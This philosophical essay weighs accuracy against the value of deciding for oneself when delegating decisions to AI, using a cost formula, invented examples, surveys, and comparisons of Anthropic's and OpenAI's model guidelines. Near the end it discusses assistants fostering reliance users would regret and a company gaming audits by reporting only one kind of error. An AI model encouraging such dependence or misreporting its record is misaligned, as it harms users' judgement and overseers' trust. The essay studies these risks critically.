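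People who agree that accuracy and deciding for oneself both matter can still disagree about how to weigh them. Some would weigh the two against each other and delegate whenever accuracy matters more. Others would bar machines from certain decisions, however accurate the machines became. A third option is to let people delegate any particular decision, as long as each person keeps enough decisions for herself.

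### A rule for a single decision

We can write the balancing view as a rule. Let *s* be the cost of an error, and let *a* and *h* be the chances that the AI and the human are right. If the human decides, errors cost *s*(1 − *h*) on average, and she spends effort *t*. If the AI decides, errors cost *s*(1 − *a*), but somebody loses *v*, the value of deciding, and *k*, the cost of lost capacity, such as a doctor's fading skill. Delegating is better when

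*s*(1 − *a*) + *v* + *k* < *s*(1 − *h*) + *t*,

which rearranges to

*s*(*a* − *h*) + *t* > *v* + *k*.

The left side is the gain from delegating and the right side is the loss. If the human can hear the AI's advice before deciding, *h* should be her chance of being right after hearing it.

The losses all need the same unit. The examples below use hours of ordinary life that someone would give up, and every number in them is invented.

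| | *s* | *a* | *h* | *t* | Gain | *v* | *k* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving route | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tumour scan | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1 | 301 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Prison sentence | 4,320 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 8 | 440 | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| Choice of career | 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 100 | 600 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

A wrong route wastes half an hour, and most drivers who follow satellite navigation lose only a little of their sense of direction. Someone who loves finding her own way might set *v* at an hour, so she should use a map.

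The AI is only three percentage points more accurate than a person at reading the scan. But an error shortens the patient's life by an average of 10,000 hours, a little over a year, so using the AI saves an average of 300 hours per patient. Few patients would give up anywhere near that much time to have a person read the image.

The sentencing example assumes that a sentence can be right or wrong, which Solove and Matsumi would dispute. A wrong sentence keeps a man in prison 180 days too long, so the machine's greater accuracy saves him 18 days on average. After adding the effort saved and subtracting the lost capacity, the machine should decide unless having a human judge is worth more to him than 360 hours, or 15 days, of freedom. The table assumes it is worth about three weeks. Three weeks wouldn't justify a human verdict in Owen's trial, where an innocent man would lose an average of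 3.6 months by having the less accurate judge. Someone who weighs accuracy against the value of a human decision could therefore want a machine to establish guilt and a person to pass sentence.

Clara's choice of career shows how much difference advice makes. If hearing the AI's prediction raises her own chance of choosing well from 60 to 68 per cent, delegating gains her 200 hours instead of 600, and half of those 200 come from sparing her the agonising. Her lost capacity alone cancels this gain, so she should decide for herself if deciding has any value at all.

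The effects of lost capacity can appear quickly. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is a study of 13 junior software developers. One participant avoided using AI for business rules (the client's requirements for how the software should work) to stay familiar with the project. Another let AI write such a rule for a financial project without mastering it. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the work.

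### When the value of deciding has no fixed price

If *v* were a fixed amount, high enough stakes would always favour the more accurate party. But people often want to choose a husband or a career themselves precisely because so much depends on it. If *v* is a share *c* of the stakes, the rule becomes

*s*(*a* − *h* − *c*) + *t* > *k*.

In the career example, *c* is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2, while the AI's lead is only 0.1, so raising the stakes strengthens Clara's case for deciding herself. The AI would need a lead of more than 20 percentage points before higher stakes counted in its favour. For the scan, *c* is only 0.0005, even though a life may depend on the reading. A decision seems to be worth making oneself when it expresses what one cares about, which is true of many important decisions but not of reading a scan.

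The rule also adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. In the sentencing example, the court saves the effort and the defendant loses the human judge. If sentencing took the court 150 hours instead of 8, the gain would rise to 582 hours and, under the rule, the machine should take over, although nothing had changed for the defendant. Similarly, if the radiologist enjoyed reading scans so much that *v* was 300 hours, the loss would be 320 hours against a gain of 301, and the rule would have the hospital keep her on the job at her patients' expense.

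One repair is to ignore any *v* that belongs to someone who doesn't suffer from the errors. This solves the radiologist case, but it also ignores parents' interest in choosing their child's school, which seems to count for something even though it's the child who has to go there. So we have to settle who has a claim to make the decision before we use the formula.

It may also be impossible to compare *v* with lives or years in prison. A defendant may be unable to say whether having a human judge is worth 15 extra days in prison. If the two options were equally good for him, reducing the extra time to 14 days should make the human judge the better option, but he may still be unable to answer. Raz and Ruth Chang have both used arguments of this form to show that two options may not be equally good even though neither is better. But it is hard to rule out that the defendant simply doesn't know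 his own preferences.

Even so, the rule works at the extremes. Nearly anyone would accept an extra minute in prison to have a human judge, but hardly anyone would accept an extra ten years. Governments also put a money value on preventing a death when they decide which roads to make safer, though nobody has shown that there is one correct figure. Between the extremes, the rule leaves a range in which someone has to choose. If the choice affects only one person, she should make it.

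### One dinner and every dinner

Balancing accuracy against the value of deciding is hardest when delegated choices add up. A person loses practically nothing by letting an assistant choose tonight's dinner, but she loses a great deal by letting it choose all her meals, friends, holidays and jobs, even if each of those choices passed the rule on its own.

Another invented example shows how this can happen. A woman makes 1,000 equally important decisions a year and gains an hour from each one she delegates. She loses *n*²/500 hours in total by delegating *n* of them, so the loss grows faster than the number of decisions. She loses 0.002 hours, or about seven seconds, on the first. If she assumes that she will lose the same amount on each of the rest, she will delegate all 1,000 and expect to be 998 hours better off. In fact she will gain 1,000 hours and lose 2,000. She would do best to stop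 at 250, because she would lose slightly more than the hour she gains by delegating the 251st.

The balancing view can in principle handle this by letting *v* and *k* depend on how much she has already handed over, but in practice she can't see how they change as she delegates more. Each decision looks harmless when she delegates it, and since they are all equally important, she can't point to one that she was wrong to give up. The training school for caseworkers closed in a similar way, but there each agency ignored losses that fell on others. This woman bears the whole loss herself, so she doesn't need a law to prevent it and can simply resolve to keep some decisions.

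One approach is to require each person to keep enough decisions of her own, without specifying which ones. Clara could let an AI system choose her job if she chose her husband, and nobody would have to show that delegating the choice of job was a mistake. The number of decisions can't be the only test, because someone could choose her own clothes and meals every day and leave everything else to a machine. The decisions she keeps must also be varied and important enough to exercise her judgement, and she must live with the results, but nobody knows how many such decisions a good life requires.

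A requirement that people keep some decisions for themselves is hardest to apply to those who have few left. A resident of a care home may have no say in when she gets up or who helps her wash, and choosing dinner may be one of the last decisions she makes. Suppose a program would choose meals that are better for her heart. Someone with many other decisions to make could let the program choose and lose nothing, but the resident would have to keep choosing, at some risk to her health. That seems right if she wants to choose, but harsh if she is tired and would rather not. The home could often do better by letting her make some of the other decisions again.

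The requirement also doesn't help people who object to how others decide their cases. A judge who leaves every sentencing decision to a machine may still make plenty of decisions at home, but that doesn't answer the defendant, whose objection isn't that either of them makes too few decisions.

### Closing a decision whatever the gain

Someone who thinks the state owes that defendant a human judge may want to ban machines from sentencing altogether, as Weizenbaum did, however much the machines improve. A ban has a practical advantage where *v* is hard to measure, because a ministry that wants to save money on judges will be tempted to conclude that human judgement isn't worth much.

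AI companies face a similar choice between rules and case-by-case judgement when they decide how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement, but thinks firm rules make sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping to make weapons capable of mass killing. Anthropic wants Claude to use these to rule out actions, without weighing them against anything else. It accepts that they will sometimes give the wrong answer, because it expects the benefits of breaking them to outweigh the harm "rarely, if ever". So Anthropic weighed the benefits and harms in advance, when it chose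 the prohibitions.

A legislature could bar AI from sentencing for the same reason. But Claude can always obey its prohibitions by refusing to act, whereas a court can't refuse to decide. If the law excludes AI, a judge has to pass the sentence, and judges will keep making the errors they make now.

The view is weakest when both kinds of error are terrible and no safe default exists. Social workers who suspect abuse must decide whether to take a child from her parents, and those parents have as strong a claim as anyone to have a person look at their case. Suppose that in every 1,000 such cases, social workers leave 40 children with parents who then injure them badly, while a machine would leave 20 and break up no more innocent families. Anyone who would keep this decision closed to machines whatever the gain has to accept 20 more badly injured children in every 1,000 cases. A defender could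 make an exception for gains this large, but that amounts to balancing with a very high *v*.

The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic's usage policy, in the version effective from 12 November 2026, also forbids customers from using Claude to decide whom to investigate, arrest or charge. The policy allows recommendations that affect someone's health or finances, but a qualified person must be able to review them and the person affected must know that AI was involved, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. These rules may reflect doubts about accuracy or fear of misuse, so they don't show that Anthropic would still forbid using AI to decide whom to charge if it were reliable.

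### What people say they want to keep

Since *v* varies so much from person to person, it seems sensible to ask people about it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 everyday tasks, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person considered one task from every area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The average answers were:

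| Area of life | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Respondents gave the AI the entire task in only 15 per cent of all answers, and none of it in 16 per cent. For mental health, they gave it none of the task in 32 per cent of answers.

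Trust in the AI had the strongest association with these answers. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more automation, after adjusting for the survey's other measures. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, the survey's closest measure of *v*, was associated with only 0.08 points less. Respondents were told to assume that the AI could do the task, but not that it would do it as well as a person. Many were therefore probably expressing doubts about its accuracy.

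Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Of the free-text answers they could classify, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task, including 26 per cent that asked for both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did, so people may care more about taking part in the work than about approving the result. The researchers collected these answers only from people who wanted at least some automation, and all the tasks were hypothetical.

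Software developers already give work to AI, and many insist on approving it. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people by the most freedom each answer would allow AI, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the sorting. In 74 per cent of answers, the most developers would allow was for AI to produce work that takes effect only after a developer approves it. Another 10 per cent would let AI decide unless someone vetoed the decision, and 16 per cent accepted full automation. For design and planning, and for work such as mentoring and communication, the median answer allowed AI only to make suggestions.

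The more a developer identified with a task, the less willing they were to let AI decide without their approval. An increase of one standard deviation in identification was associated with 22 per cent lower odds of being willing, and a similar increase in how demanding the task was with 20 per cent higher odds. One developer who loved coding said there was too much work to keep doing it alone. In the rule, identity behaves like *v* and demand like *t*. The task's importance made no significant difference, which fits the suggestion that *v* depends more on what a decision expresses than on the stakes. But these associations are weak. The measured factors together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in how much freedom developers would give AI, and stable differences between individuals explained far more. The developers also all worked for one company that is keen on AI, and only about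 15 per cent of those invited replied.

For decisions about a person's own life, such answers are some of the best evidence about *v*. If Clara says she wants to choose her own job, that is a reason to let her, whatever the average person thinks. But preferences can't settle the whole question, partly because they also reflect things other than the value of deciding. Someone who wants a human therapist because she thinks an AI would give bad advice might change her mind if the AI proved reliable. A developer who hands over decisions to meet a deadline may wish he had time to make them.

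Preferences also change. In the Microsoft study, developers with more experience of AI would give it more freedom. They may have learned that it works, or they may have got used to deciding less, and a survey taken at one time can't show which. Choudhuri and colleagues expect that new models will again change which tasks developers delegate, so they think any fixed list of tasks to withhold from AI is brittle.

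People in both studies answered questions about their own tasks, one at a time. Someone willing to delegate each of nine tasks might still object to delegating all nine, but neither study tested this. Neither study surveyed the people affected by the decisions, such as defendants or users of the developers' software, and a judge's wish to delegate sentencing is weak evidence about what she owes the defendant.

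### Reliance that a person would endorse

Companies that make AI assistants have to decide how much reliance to encourage before philosophers agree on these questions. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives and to avoid paternalism.

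This test allows for differences between people. A driver who wants to know her city and one who just wants to get home can use the same assistant differently, and both can be right. The test also requires more than the user being happy now, which matters because Sharma and colleagues found that users often gave high ratings to conversations in which they handed over their judgement. In that respect it resembles Koralus's view that a judgement is a person's own if they would still hold it after being asked the right questions.

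OpenAI puts more emphasis on what users ask for. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public standard for how its models should behave, calls the assistant a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. This includes the freedom to use and customise the tool as they like. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

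If Clara asked which job to take and wanted only an answer, both approaches would probably allow the assistant to give her one. They could differ if she had been asking it about everything for years. Anthropic's test gives Claude a reason to consider whether she would endorse that reliance on reflection. A model that maximised her freedom to use it would have no such reason, but it would be less likely to misjudge her and withhold help she really wanted. If the user is a judge, neither approach protects the defendant, who has no say in her reliance on the assistant even if she would endorse it after long reflection.

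In most conversations, Claude itself has to apply Anthropic's test by guessing what a stranger would think after reflecting, often from a few messages. Anthropic trains Claude to make that guess and earns money when people use it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude is central to the company's commercial success, and they tell it not to encourage reliance that doesn't serve the user. Acknowledging this and giving that instruction don't remove the conflict of interest, so someone outside the company should be able to check the results.

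A check is easier to imagine for emotional dependence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped OpenAI define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it. Independent clinicians could use such definitions to measure how often the model responded as it should in a sample of conversations. No profession has a comparable definition of relying too much on advice about jobs or promises.

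For those, auditors would have to ask the users. They could show volunteers a list of every decision they had left to an assistant over six months, ask which ones they would rather have made themselves, and compare the answers with the model's predictions. The model would make two kinds of mistake, encouraging reliance that people regret and discouraging reliance that they endorse. A company that reported only one kind could look good by letting its model make more of the other. Some volunteers, chosen at random, should first spend a month without the assistant, since people who have forgotten what deciding is like may endorse almost anything. The sample should also include people who had already given up the assistant, or the audit would miss many of those who regretted using it.

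Even a careful audit would cover only one company's product. If Clara asks one company's assistant about her job, another's about her marriage and a third's about her money, only she can see how much she has handed over in total. Once a year, she could list the decisions she left to a machine and make one of them herself to find out whether she misses deciding.
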